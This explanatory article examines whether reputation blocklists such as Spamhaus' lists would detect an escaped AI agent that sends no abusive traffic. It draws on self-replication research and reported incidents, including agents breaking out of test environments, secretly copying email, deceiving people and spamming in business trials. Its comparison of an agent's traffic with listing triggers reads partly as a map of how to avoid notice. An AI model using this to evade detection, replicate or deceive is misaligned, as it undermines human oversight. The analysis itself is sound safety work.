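# Would reputation blocklists detect networks that host low-noise rogue AI agents?

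## Reputation blocklists and the low-noise rogue agent

A reputation blocklist is a published list of internet addresses, domain names or networks that its operator judges abusive. Mail servers, firewalls and network operators use these lists to refuse traffic. Blocklists developed in response to spam, and most entries are still based on observed activity, such as junk mail, a scan for weak machines, or a server that controls malware. An AI agent that has escaped its developer's control, runs on a rented server and earns money from ordinary-looking work might do none of these things. Would such an agent ever be listed, and if so, would anyone learn from the entry that an AI was there?

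### Addresses, networks and hosting

Machines on the internet reach each other through IP addresses, numbers that tell the network where to deliver data. In IPv4, the older and still common format, people write an address as four numbers between 0 and 255, such as 192.0.2.99 (from a block reserved for examples). A telephone company, university or cloud provider holds one or more blocks of addresses and announces them to neighbouring networks, which pass the announcement on until routers elsewhere have a path to them. A network that announces addresses under a single operator is called an autonomous system and has its own number. The Domain Name System (DNS) is a separate directory that turns readable domain names into addresses.

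A hosting company rents out computers, or parts of them, in data centres. Some hosts run their own autonomous system, while others lease address space from someone who does. A customer who rents a server gets an address from the host and gives it back on leaving, and the next customer may be assigned the same one. An outsider can look up which network announces an address, and often which host uses it, but can't tell from the address who rents the machine or what software it runs.

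This arrangement matters because an address can get a bad reputation from a previous tenant or from its neighbours. A listing by association is one that a blocklist operator makes because of the address's network or hosting company, rather than activity from the address itself.

### One lookup from start to finish

Suppose a program on the machine at 192.0.2.99 tries to deliver an email. It connects to the recipient's mail server on port 25, the usual port for mail between servers. According to *SMTP session phases*, a technical guide from the blocklist operator Spamhaus, the sending machine then sends its own name, the sender's email address, the recipient's address and finally the message. The receiving server can therefore check the connecting IP address before any of the message arrives.

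The administrator of that server has set it to query a blocklist. For checks on IP addresses, Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions* recommends Zen, which combines three of the organisation's lists. The query travels through DNS, as if the server were looking up an ordinary domain name. The server reverses the four numbers, which gives 99.2.0.192, adds the name of the Zen zone to the end, and looks up the result. It reverses the numbers because a domain name starts with its most specific part and an IP address ends with it. According to Egressif's guide to sender reputation, which works through this same example, the procedure comes from a technical specification called RFC 5782, so one mail server can query many different lists in the same way.

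If the address is on the list, the lookup returns a code in the form of an IP address, such as 127.0.0.2, whose value can indicate which list holds the entry or why. The list's operator may also store a short text reason under the same name, according to the ZyTrax DNS reference guide. If the address is not on the list, the lookup returns the standard error for a name that does not exist. Spamhaus (2019) added a separate range of codes for faults in the query itself so that administrators would not mistake an error for a bad reputation.

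If the blocklist returns a match, the receiving server can refuse the transaction before the sender transmits the message. Otherwise, it accepts the message and checks the headers and any links in the text against further lists.

The lookup happened only because 192.0.2.99 contacted a server that checks the addresses that connect to it, so a quiet agent that sends no mail never triggers one. The "no such name" error can mean either that the blocklist operator examined the address and found nothing wrong, or that the operator never had a reason to look.

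A firewall typically holds its own copy of a list of address ranges and discards traffic to or from them, whatever program sent it. Spamhaus' *Our Datasets* describes one such list, which covers the networks Spamhaus considers the worst, and advises readers to "drop all traffic". An agent on a listed network would lose contact with every site that follows this advice, even if it had never sent an email.

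### Where blocklist operators get their data

Blocklist operators can list only what they know about. In dotmagazine's interview *Real-Time Threat Intelligence in an AI-Driven Threat Landscape* (2026), Carel Bitter, the chief executive of Spamhaus Technology, said the company's main sources are large distributed sensor networks, data exchanged with trusted third parties (including other networks), and reports from users. Automated tools process all of this data, though Bitter said human expertise remains critical.

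The spam trap, an email address that no person uses, is a long-established kind of sensor. A "pristine" trap has never belonged to anybody, so there is almost no innocent reason to send mail to it. LimesIndex's *Using the DNSBL*, the documentation for a small public blocklist, shows the link between traps and listings unusually clearly. One return code stands for hits on pristine traps or for aggregate volume, and another means that a trap, a honeypot and some other signal all point to the same address.

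A honeypot is a decoy system that attracts intruders and records what they do. In 2026, the security firm Symantec ran one that posed as an unprotected AI service and logged more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). Symantec published the results as research, not as a blocklist, but they give an idea of how much a decoy can collect passively.

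Spamhaus also runs malware samples in a controlled environment, on its Sandnet platform, and collects the signals they give off before and during execution. Its partner abuse.ch concentrates on malware and the command-and-control servers that direct it. Many networks supply the ranges of their own addresses that should never send mail directly to other people's servers. Analysts also use passive DNS, a running record of which names have pointed to which addresses, to follow malicious infrastructure as it moves.

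Most of these sources would miss a quiet agent. Traps and honeypots only detect addresses that contact a decoy, malware analysis requires a captured sample, and user reports require someone with a complaint. Passive DNS is the exception, since it could well contain a trace of any domain the agent registered, abusive or not. But Spamhaus describes using it to work outwards from a known threat, and with a quiet agent there is no known threat to start from.

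Scale does not obviously make up for this. Spamhaus says it analyses 7.5 million IP addresses every 24 hours, which is fewer than one in 500 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible IPv4 addresses. An interviewer for dotmagazine put the daily number in the billions and Bitter did not correct it, so much must depend on what counts as analysis. Either way, analysing an address more often helps only if there is something to detect.

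### Which rogue agents the question concerns

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that let it carry out a long series of steps towards a goal. Here, a rogue AI agent means an AI system that acts over long periods on computers its developer and lawful operators do not control. A rented server is a borderline case because the hosting company can always switch it off, but it counts as long as the company does not know that its customer is an AI system.

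News reports use "rogue" more loosely. In Boston 25 News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, an agent "goes rogue" when it acts beyond its assigned task, which can happen inside a developer's data centre. Some researchers dislike the word. Vishal Misra, a Columbia University computer scientist, argued in Boston 25 News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that the agents in the summer's incidents had done what their training rewarded, inside test environments with very lax security. His objection concerns motive and blame, but whether a blocklist detects an agent depends only on where the agent runs and what it sends.

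On that point the most useful scheme comes from Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, who separates four types:

- breaking in, or unauthorised access to somebody else's system;
- breaking out of the environment meant to contain the AI;
- full escape;
- insider infiltration.

On 9 October 2026, he wrote that breaking in and breaking out had already happened, but that full escape and insider infiltration remained hypothetical. His running example was the July attack in which OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

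Existing sensors are designed to detect break-ins, whether by a human or an AI. Insider infiltration, judging by its name, would take place on an organisation's own machines, and its traffic would come from addresses with good reputations. The question about blocklists therefore concerns full escape, the only case in which an AI settles for the long term on outside hardware, at an address that a list might eventually include. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with technological risk, described such an escape to Boston 25 News. The agent arranges to run on hardware outside the developer's control, and nobody turns it off because either it pays its own bills or "the people who are paying just don't know that you're there".

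Aguirre's two branches would look different from outside. An agent that pays is a customer in good standing, while one that runs unnoticed at somebody else's expense has probably broken into something first, and the break-in may leave traces even if the agent does nothing detectable afterwards.

On the public record, the escaped rogue agent still appears to be hypothetical in December 2026. On 30 November, Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, sorted the year's headlines into a containment failure (the Hugging Face attack), misconfigured evaluations at Anthropic, a problem of trust between an agent and its host machine, and a controlled honeypot study. None of the four is a full escape. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes another incident, disclosed by OpenAI on 18 November, in which an agent wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to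 an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. In the same article, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. That is the closest to an exception, but it happened on the developer's own machines, and the developer detected suspicious activity within days. The warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of agents could take over the internet is still a forecast. American outages revived that warning in November, but IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations pointed to ordinary technical faults.

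This evidence covers only escapes that somebody noticed. A quiet escape that succeeded would not appear in it, so the absence of reports shows little more than that no case is known.

### What makes an agent low-noise

A low-noise agent is a rogue AI agent that sends no spam, scans, attacks or malware traffic. By contrast, the agent whose instructions Symantec's honeypot captured was noisy, though it had not escaped from anyone, since criminals wrote and ran it. They gave it around 74 tools and told it to scan for targets, exploit common web software, steal databases and credentials, and install cryptocurrency miners. It could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. It used other people's AI models, which it found by searching the internet for unprotected ones, and one of the models it found was Symantec's honeypot.

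Running a model always costs someone money, as Symantec observed, whether in processing time or in fees, and this constrains every such agent. An agent can steal the computing power, which risks running into a honeypot, or buy it, which requires an income. A paying agent would presumably send encrypted web traffic to the company that runs the model, to its own hosting company, and to the sites where it works and gets paid, much as a small software business does.

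"Low-noise" describes an agent's traffic, not its conduct. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* recounts that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested two leading models in the summer of 2026, the models tried to trick people into adding malware to an open-source project. The malware would disqualify an agent from being called low-noise, but the deception need not, because a false identity and a plausible message travel over the same channels as honest ones. A low-noise agent could defraud its clients every day without doing anything a spam trap would record.

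### Two meanings of "detect", three outcomes

Saying that a blocklist detects a rogue agent can mean either that the agent's address or network appears on the list or that someone learns a rogue agent is there. Either can happen without the other. LimesIndex's published codes cover spam, attempts to misuse a mail server, agreement among several signals, and manual or policy decisions, so an administrator who received one could not tell an AI from a careless business or a hijacked camera. A hosting company might also work out that a customer was a rogue agent, close the account and never tell a blocklist operator.

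For the agent's address there are three possible outcomes.

**Never listed.** No source supplies anything about the address, and lookups return the same error as they do for any small company's server.

An address may also be listed because of where it is or what surrounds it. Spamhaus lists home-type address ranges by policy, and it lists newly registered or newly observed domains for 24 hours regardless of what they do. A neighbour's spam or a disreputable host could also get an address listed. Such a listing might hamper the agent, perhaps severely if firewalls act on it, but it would provide no information about the agent and would apply equally to every other tenant in the range.

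A network may be **listed because of the agent** if somebody notices and reports something the agent did and the blocklist operator acts on it. Since traps, honeypots and malware analysis don't apply here, the most likely sources are a user's report, information from another network, or an analyst's own investigation. Even then, the entry might record fraud or a false identity without mentioning the AI. Only a listing prompted by the agent's actions could count as detection in both senses.

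Nobody appears to have tested directly which outcome is usual, for instance by running a harmless, quiet agent on rented servers for some months and watching the lists, so the evidence is indirect. The written rules of the main blocklists show what their operators mean to catch. Trials of AI agents and the evaluation group METR's account of rogue replication help show whether an agent could support itself without abusive traffic. Records from abuse-tolerant hosting companies, which knowingly ignore complaints about customers, show how often a bad network escapes listing. Case reports describe how people noticed the escaped agents of 2026, and covert remote workers before them. Experiments on network traffic test whether an AI agent is recognisable from its traffic alone.

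## What the listing rules would catch

Spamhaus publishes a policy for each of its lists. These policies come closest to showing whether a quiet agent would be listed, but they are incomplete. For the *Exploits Blocklist (XBL)*, which covers hijacked machines, Spamhaus gives examples of behaviour that leads to an entry but withholds the exact triggers so that criminals can't work around them. For its main list, it introduces the examples of security threats with "including but not limited to". An agent that matches none of the published criteria could still match an unpublished one.

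The unpublished rules seem to cover the same kinds of abuse but rely on less obvious signs, though little is known about them. In August 2025 a member of the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG) reported that the group's mailing-list servers were on a Spamhaus spam list. Levine (2025), who took the entry for a rare false positive, replied in the thread *NANOG Mailing List IPV4 hosts are in Spamhaus RBL* that the list uses a variety of clues, some of them "quite obscure". His example was a link to a domain that shares its name servers with phishing sites, which is still a clue from the content of email.

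There is also little reason to expect a hidden rule about AI. In *Policy in Action*, the slides for a NANOG talk, Spamhaus' industry liaison Stith (2024) wrote that reputation providers look at tactics, techniques and procedures, "not users". On that principle, it makes no difference whether a person or an AI is behind an address.

### The criteria, list by list

The lists vary greatly in size and in how much human work goes into them. A team of investigators maintains the Spamhaus Blocklist (SBL), which Spamhaus puts at 30,000 to 40,000 entries. Software compiles Spamhaus' *Combined Spam Sources (CSS)*, which normally has 2 to 4 million entries, and the XBL has about 2 million. Spamhaus reports that its *Policy Blocklist (PBL)* covers more than 1.4 billion IPv4 addresses, almost 40% of the routable total, and that its *Botnet Controller List (BCL)* has 500 to 2,000 entries. The BCL covers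 servers that send commands to botnets, which are groups of malware-infected machines that somebody controls remotely.

Spamhaus' *Don't Route Or Peer Lists (DROP)* describes a "drop all traffic" list for firewalls, which is a small subset of the SBL. ASN-DROP serves the same purpose for whole autonomous systems.

| List | What leads to an entry | Data behind it | What goes on the list | How an entry ends |
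|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBL | Abusers control an address, use it or have it available for spam or other abuse "that threatens networks or users" | Investigators' research | Addresses and ranges; sometimes a whole network | The network owner asks once the abuse has stopped, and Spamhaus decides |
| CSS | Low-reputation email, including mail from hacked or badly configured servers | Automated analysis of mail on port 25; always several events | One IPv4 address, or an IPv6 block of the size one customer normally gets | It usually expires three days after the last detection; limited self-removal |
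| XBL | Signs that a machine is infected, insecure or hijacked | Automated detection of malware contacts, password guessing and similar behaviour | Single addresses | It expires some time after the behaviour stops, or the user requests removal |
| PBL | A policy that a range should not send mail directly | Declarations by network owners; Spamhaus' own research | Mostly ranges | The owner changes the range, or a mail-server operator excludes one address for a year |
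| BCL | An active server that controls a botnet | Checks several times a day that the server is still active | Single IPv4 addresses | The host fixes the problem and requests removal |
| DROP | A cybercrime group or abuse-tolerant host controls a range | Evidence from investigators, with daily re-evaluation | Ranges | It goes when the matching SBL entry goes |
| ASN-DROP | Professional spammers or criminals have hijacked or leased a network that sends "no legitimate traffic" | Observation of the network, and an algorithm | Whole autonomous systems | The operator requests removal |

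For SBL entries, Spamhaus also emails the network or hosting company responsible for the address. It sends similar notices about botnet controllers, and in one about an address connected with the Rhadamanthys malware, it asked what corrective action the host had taken. Such a message would give someone at the host a reason to look at the account, and the host knows who pays for it and how. A listing for an unrelated reason could therefore lead the host to discover an agent.

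### One day of a quiet agent's traffic

Suppose an agent rents a server from an ordinary hosting company. It has no model of its own, so at every step it sends a request to an inference provider, a company that runs AI models for customers over the internet. During the day it also reads websites, finishes a programming job for a client on a freelance marketplace, exchanges a few messages with that client and pays its bills. The table compares each type of connection with the closest published trigger.

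| Connection | Nearest trigger | What would have to be different for an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to the inference provider | SBL: trespass on other people's computers | The agent would have to break into an account or a private model |
| Visits to websites | XBL: frequent contact with sinkholes | The visits would have to repeat in the way malware does; one stray click would not be enough |
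| Delivery of finished work to the marketplace | SBL: hosting of malware or of software for spammers | The agent would have to offer such files from its own server |
| Messages through the marketplace or a webmail service | CSS: low-reputation email | The agent's server would have to deliver mail itself, on port 25 |
| Payments to the host and the provider | None | No address list has a criterion that concerns payments |
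| Name lookups and software updates | XBL: frequent contact with sinkholes | The server would have to pick up malware |

(A sinkhole is a server that researchers run in place of one that malware used to contact, so that infected machines reveal themselves by calling it.)

None of these connections would trigger a listing by itself. Of the other lists, the BCL does not apply because no infected machine receives commands from the agent's server. The PBL, DROP and ASN-DROP depend on who controls a range and what it is for, not on what one tenant does on a given day. It also makes no difference whether the agent sends its provider 200 requests or 20,000, because none of the published triggers depends on the number of ordinary web requests.

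A quiet agent is most likely to get listed because of its email, for example if it sets up its own mail server to send invoices. Spamhaus warns that CSS can pick up badly configured senders, such as a machine that identifies itself to other mail servers as "localhost.localdomain", and that one faulty setting in a popular hosting control panel makes a server look very much like a spambot. A CSS listing always requires several events, so a single invoice should be safe, but regular, honest invoices from a badly configured server might trigger one. A swindler who sends messages through a large webmail company's servers is at less risk from CSS. If the agent did get listed, the entry would normally expire three days after the last detection.

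The answer is less clear for an agent that runs unnoticed on somebody else's server without paying for it. Spamhaus's grounds for an XBL entry include security problems that allow unauthorised access and malicious activity "unknown to its legitimate user", which describes such an agent fairly well. An agent that rents its server falls outside that definition because it is the legitimate user, at least as far as the host knows. But Spamhaus adds an address to the XBL only when it has "compelling evidence", and an unnoticed agent that stays quiet after the break-in provides very little.

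If the agent runs its own model on the server it rents, it needs a more powerful and expensive machine, and it has to download the model at the start. After the download, it sends no requests to an inference provider, and everything else in the table stays the same. Those requests never matched a trigger, so removing them doesn't affect whether the blocklists list the network. But it does mean that no inference provider receives the agent's prompts, from which it might have noticed the agent, or has an account it could close.

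An agent with copies on several rented servers is a harder case. If one copy gave orders to the rest, its server would act somewhat like a botnet controller. The BCL's wording would probably still exclude it, because the list covers only servers that cybercriminals operate to control malware-infected machines, and these copies would be running on rented ones. An investigator who found the arrangement might well take a broader view and use the SBL.

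### Listings that need no abusive traffic

The PBL is the only one of these lists that counts an absence of email towards a listing. Network owners declare some of its ranges, and Spamhaus adds others. Spamhaus' *The Policy Blocklist* explains that the added ranges are networks where Spamhaus sees no email for long periods and where the DNS names are missing or generic. A rented server in a cloud provider's address pool could easily fit that description, and the same post includes the cloud among the best candidates for the list. So a quiet agent has a fair chance of being on the PBL, along with all the quiet servers around it.

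According to Spamhaus, a PBL entry is never the result of anything an end user did, and most legitimate connections to websites come from addresses on the list. Such an entry would hardly hinder the agent unless it tried to deliver mail directly. The exception is websites that misuse the data, such as online forums that check visitors against the PBL despite Spamhaus' advice and end up blocking ordinary users.

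The SBL, by contrast, lists addresses that appear to Spamhaus to be under the control of spammers and other abusers, in use by them, or "made available for use by" them. The last criterion lets Spamhaus list a range before any abuse has happened there, if it knows who is offering the range and for what purpose. The SBL has a separate category for abuse-tolerant hosting, which covers services whose operators take "explicit or tacit actions" not to disconnect customers who spam or commit cybercrime.

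Stith's slides describe a case in which Spamhaus used this power. A service called RDP.monster advertised servers with anonymous registration, and Spamhaus regarded it as an abuse-tolerant host. (RDP, the Remote Desktop Protocol, lets a customer operate a Windows machine remotely.) On paper, its autonomous system belonged to a man in Dinant, Belgium, whom Stith calls a "strawman". Spamhaus increased the pressure with SBL listings and through the upstream networks that connected the system to the internet. A mistake then revealed that a French company, Stellar Group SAS, was behind the infrastructure. Stellar Group moved to its own autonomous system, and Spamhaus put a block of 256 addresses, leased from a Bulgarian broker, on the SBL and on DROP. According to the slides, knowing who owned the network was "sufficient to preventively list" it.

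A quiet agent that had rented one of those 256 addresses would have been listed with everyone else, so listing by association can reach an agent that sends no abusive traffic. The case is weaker evidence about how often that happens, because Spamhaus picked it for a talk about its own methods and, by Stith's account, the link to Stellar Group was discovered only because somebody had been careless. Counting the quiet customers of such hosts who were in fact listed would require the hosts' own records.

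Spamhaus made the preventive listing because of the connection to a host it already considered abusive. Stith mentions the anonymous registration only as something the service advertised, and nothing in the slides suggests that Spamhaus would list a host merely for not checking its customers' names. If it did, its listings would also be a useful filter for rogue agents, because an agent without identity papers has an obvious reason to look for a host that doesn't ask for any.

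Customers of a host that is negligent rather than criminal can be affected too. If a network ignores SBL listings for long enough, or keeps claiming to have removed a spammer who then reappears, Spamhaus may extend the listing to larger ranges or to the entire network. Stith calls this a last resort and says there are very few such escalations. In a discussion on NANOG's community forum, *Spamhaus flags any IP announced by our ASN as a criminal network*, a network operator objected that the affected addresses had nothing to do with the server-rental business that was attracting complaints. Another participant replied that a network that carries a bad customer's traffic and takes no action may get flagged itself. The operator had an interest in playing down the problem, but both seem to have accepted that an address could be affected even if no abuse came from it.

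DROP has a narrower reach. Spamhaus leaves out any address space that belongs to a legitimate network, even if the network has reassigned it to a confirmed spammer. An agent on a mainstream cloud service therefore can't end up on DROP, whatever it does. ASN-DROP is stricter still, requiring that a listed network send "no legitimate traffic". Read literally, that condition would exclude a whole autonomous system from the list if it had a single honest tenant, and from outside a quiet agent would look like an honest tenant. Spamhaus presumably doesn't apply the condition that strictly. In *The return of the ASN-DROP*, Arnold (2023) describes these lists as "coarse filters" for the worst networks and expects more sophisticated threats to get through.

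An agent's risk of an accusatory listing therefore depends mainly on which host accepts it as a customer, and much less on what it does there.

### Would a quiet but unlawful business count?

A low-noise agent could still break the law. It might take money for work it never delivers, write fake reviews, or do good work under a false name and pay no tax. It is unclear whether any of this counts as abuse "that threatens networks or users", because Spamhaus' SBL policy does not define the phrase and Spamhaus' practice supports both answers.

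One of Stith's other cases supports a broad reading. Investigators found malicious material on a range of about a thousand addresses in the network of KDDI, a Japanese telecommunications company, and put the range on the SBL. They then found that it held thousands of domains, all scams. New ones kept appearing, too many to list by hand, so Spamhaus' researchers recorded what the scam domains had in common and set up software to list any new domain that fit the pattern. A scam can threaten people's money without threatening their machines, so deception seems to be enough for a listing. If an agent ran a fake shop from its own server, Spamhaus could list the address on the same grounds. It could then catch the agent's later shops by their resemblance to the first, before anybody complained.

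On the other hand, Spamhaus says that it does not evaluate "the content or legality" of an email, only whether the message is unsolicited and sent in bulk. That rule is about spam and doesn't apply to everything on the SBL. But the security threats that Spamhaus gives as examples also leave evidence that an outsider can inspect or record, such as a fake login page or an attempt to guess passwords. A freelancer's false identity leaves no such evidence at the freelancer's IP address. The marketplace has the messages, and a client who feels cheated will probably complain to the marketplace or to a bank.

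So fraud that an agent hosts on its own server probably falls under the clause. Fraud committed through somebody else's platform might too, in principle, but Spamhaus would rarely have the evidence to act. Tax evasion or a false name on its own almost certainly would not qualify. The wording is loose enough that Spamhaus could perhaps list an address simply because it had learned that a rogue AI was running there. Nothing in the policy rules this out, but Spamhaus would have difficulty finding out that the AI was there.

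A victim's complaint could also lead to an entry on Spamhaus's Hash Blocklist, which covers malicious resources other than IP addresses, including email addresses and cryptocurrency wallets. A cheated client might know the agent's email address and wallet without knowing where its server was. A wallet entry would still apply if the agent moved to another host, as long as it kept the same wallet.

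### AI as "just another" automated threat

In its May 2026 interview with Spamhaus' Carel Bitter, dotmagazine also asked about criminals who use AI to make spam, phishing and malware campaigns harder to detect. Bitter said that Spamhaus had dealt successfully with automated threats for decades, and that "to some degree" AI was "just another such form", to which it responds in the same way as always. That is a reasonable answer to the question, because a phishing message has to reach its victim whether a person or an AI wrote it, and Spamhaus can list the server that sent it.

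Bitter's answer does not cover an AI that rents the server itself and attacks no one. Such an agent is automated, but it runs no campaign that a sensor could record. Nobody asked him about this case, so the omission does not show that Spamhaus has considered and dismissed it.

Bitter also says in the interview that he expects attackers to increasingly "live off the land", meaning that they will abuse legitimate infrastructure. The address then belongs to a company with many honest customers, and a blocklist operator can't list the whole range without cutting them off too. A quiet agent that used a mainstream host and a mainstream inference provider would be an extreme case of this problem.

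He also said that a wider view of a threat's infrastructure, especially in the DNS, lets Spamhaus anticipate the next stage of many campaigns. The KDDI case shows how this can work. If Spamhaus learned the habits of one escaped agent, such as how it named its domains or chose its hosts, the usual methods might work better against a second agent than against the first.

### Other operators

Smaller blocklists have similar rules. NordSpam, for example, may recheck old entries at random and delete those that no longer seem to be sources of spam. It may also tell the network's operator about the spam behind an entry, though not automatically. Unlike CSS entries, NordSpam's have no expiry date. The address of a rented server running a quiet agent might therefore be listed because of a tenant who left long ago, and it would stay listed until somebody rechecked it or the network owner requested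 removal.

Interisle's *DROP These Hosting Networks Before They Get the Drop on You* ranks whole hosting networks by the cybercrime reports they attract. The author could not confirm any abuse-tolerant hosting at one American network, but cited large numbers of phishing, malware and spam reports, several active botnet controllers and a connection to another network of interest, and left readers to decide whether to block it. Like Spamhaus, Interisle gives some weight to a network's connections to other networks, but it starts from the reports, so it would not have considered a small host with one rogue agent and no complaints.

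## Tests of whether an agent could pay its way without abusive traffic

The gap in the listing rules matters only if an agent can pay its running costs without abusive traffic. An agent that has to send spam or break into computers to keep running will eventually contact a sensor, and then the existing rules apply.

In November 2024, METR described "rogue replication" as a distinct class of threat. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises this threat as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. AI developers have since given replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic first made it a trigger for stricter safeguards, then demoted it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release.

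Air and colleagues report that success rates in the UK AI Security Institute's replication evaluations rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though the institute saw no model try to replicate spontaneously. They also cite METR's 2026 finding that the length of tasks an agent can finish alone doubles roughly every four months.

### The break-even condition

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's path to independence into four levels. At level 1, a human sponsor supplies the accounts and computing power. A level 2 agent pays its own costs but would stop if its host closed the account. At level 3, it starts new copies faster than others can shut them down, and at level 4 it also revises its own code and strategy as conditions change.

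An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue over some period, E[R], at least covers its operating costs over the same period:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The terms on the right are the costs of running the model (inference), outside tools, rented servers and storage, transaction fees, and work wasted on failures and retries. An agent that finishes only one job in ten has to cover the cost of the nine failed jobs with the income from the one that pays.

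A level 2 agent is the paying customer described earlier. Qu and colleagues think such agents could appear soon, but concede there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves over long periods.

### Tests of replication

Most tests have measured whether an agent can copy itself, not whether it can afford to. In RepliBench (2025), the UK AI Security Institute's benchmark, Black and colleagues split replication into obtaining resources, stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), installing the model on new machines, and keeping it running. Air and colleagues report that on 15 of the 20 task families, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. But RepliBench scores each skill separately and doesn't test whether an agent can combine them. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reports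 that Black's team concluded that the models of the time were not yet a credible threat, but that full replication might be possible within a few model generations.

A later benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), grades replication from copying a file to spreading across a network, and persistence from none to surviving in a machine's hardware. None of its levels depends on whether the agent can pay for the machine.

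Air and colleagues, at the security lab Palisade Research, tested the complete process in more than 1,000 runs. They told an agent on one machine to break into a second through a faulty web application, find the login details stored there, and install a model and the software to run it. A run succeeded if the installed model answered requests. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs (6%), and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in 29 of 36 (81%). Both installed Qwen, a model whose weights anyone can download, instead of copying themselves, because Claude models have no access to their own weights. A smaller Qwen model copied itself in 33% of runs, and in a separate trial it spread from one machine to three more across three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

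The rate rose from 6% to 81% because Opus 4.6 was better at moving a large model to an unfamiliar machine and getting it running, not because it was better at hacking. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs and Opus 4.6 in 35, but Opus 4 transferred the weights in only eight runs and had a working copy in two. An agent that rented its server would need the same skill but no hacking, so the result is more relevant to a quiet agent than it first appears.

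The agents in these tests spread noisily, though. Air and colleagues list four signals that could reveal a replicating agent: large file transfers, unusual use of graphics processors, new model-serving software and network scanning. The first three are visible mainly to whoever runs the machines or the network, while scans reach strangers' honeypots. Palisade's agents needed little scanning because the researchers told them which machine to attack. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to search the internet for servers that are both vulnerable and powerful enough, and the researchers think this would probably be the main bottleneck.

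The targets were also easy, with one flaw each and no defensive layers. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* describes a simulator in which Palisade extended the results to an unlimited supply of such targets. In the simulation, Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, which Palisade presents as an upper limit. Replication at close to that rate would generate an enormous amount of the break-in traffic that the XBL is designed to catch.

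### What agents have earned

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 real projects, most of them from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork. The agents received the original briefs and files. The projects had taken the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours, and their median price was $200 (mean $632.60). Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects.

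If clients paid only for acceptable work, a 2.5% success rate would bring in about $5 per attempt at the median price, or $16 at the mean. These figures probably underestimate what an agent could earn today. The results date from October 2025, and the benchmark leaves out some work that suits agents, such as back-end programming, because evaluators could not easily judge it on a web page. An agent could also choose the jobs it does best. But the benchmark's agents did not have to win contracts, and the benchmark excludes projects that require dealing with people.

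In tests with real money, agents also have to find customers, and so far they have done badly. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports that the startup gave the model a live iPhone app, $350 and a computer for 24 hours, and told it to grow the business as much as possible. The agent made some legitimate improvements to the app's code, but then spent most of the day looking for a way to advertise. Bot detection and login errors kept it off several platforms. It paid $99.50 for testers, whom it encouraged to buy the app, and repeatedly emailed existing users, but brought in no new revenue.

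In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs reports repeating the exercise with seven leading models. Each model had 72 hours, $300, a bank account, a way to take payments, an email address and the prompt "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Together they sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing except $5 that one agent paid itself.

Qwen 3.8 built a service that audits software projects, then emailed the projects' owners. When its email provider capped its messages, it bought a subscription from a second provider, which temporarily blocked the account after 113 more messages. It then used the payment company Stripe to send 50 strangers invoices totaling $12,350, because Stripe emails each invoice itself. Grok 4.5 collected job seekers' addresses from a public forum and offered to rewrite their résumés, until one recipient started a thread to ask who else was getting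 the spam. etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026) adds that Muse 1.2 ordered 6,000 fake page views after spam filters stopped it. GPT-5.6 Sol came closest to operating quietly. It sent 20 messages, spent $58 on advertising and got one $19 order, which the customer never paid for.

These are single runs by a startup that publishes its own results, and a blunt prompt with a three-day deadline encourages shortcuts. An agent with a few months' savings might behave better. The sequence still matters for blocklists, because the agents built their products without much trouble and started spamming when they needed buyers.

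Even then, most of the abusive traffic did not come from the agents' own IP addresses. The email providers and Stripe delivered the messages, so a spam trap would have recorded those companies' mail servers. Spamhaus could have listed the domains in the messages, but it probably would not have listed the IP address of the agent's own machine. The email providers acted first by capping or blocking the accounts. An agent can therefore spam thousands of people while little abusive traffic comes from its own network.

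Longer experiments have brought in some revenue, but no clear profit. Andon Labs, a startup that tests agents in real businesses, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to run a shop in San Francisco, with two human employees and a lease that costs $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). After about five months, etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reported revenue of around $20,000 and a remaining budget of just over $60,000. The AI alone also cost about $20,000, so the shop's revenue covered only that expense. A rogue agent could hardly sign a lease, but the experiment provides one of the few measurements of an agent's running costs over several months. Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson also pointed to tests in which more ruthless models made more money. If that holds generally, agents that have to earn money to keep running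 will have some incentive to misbehave.

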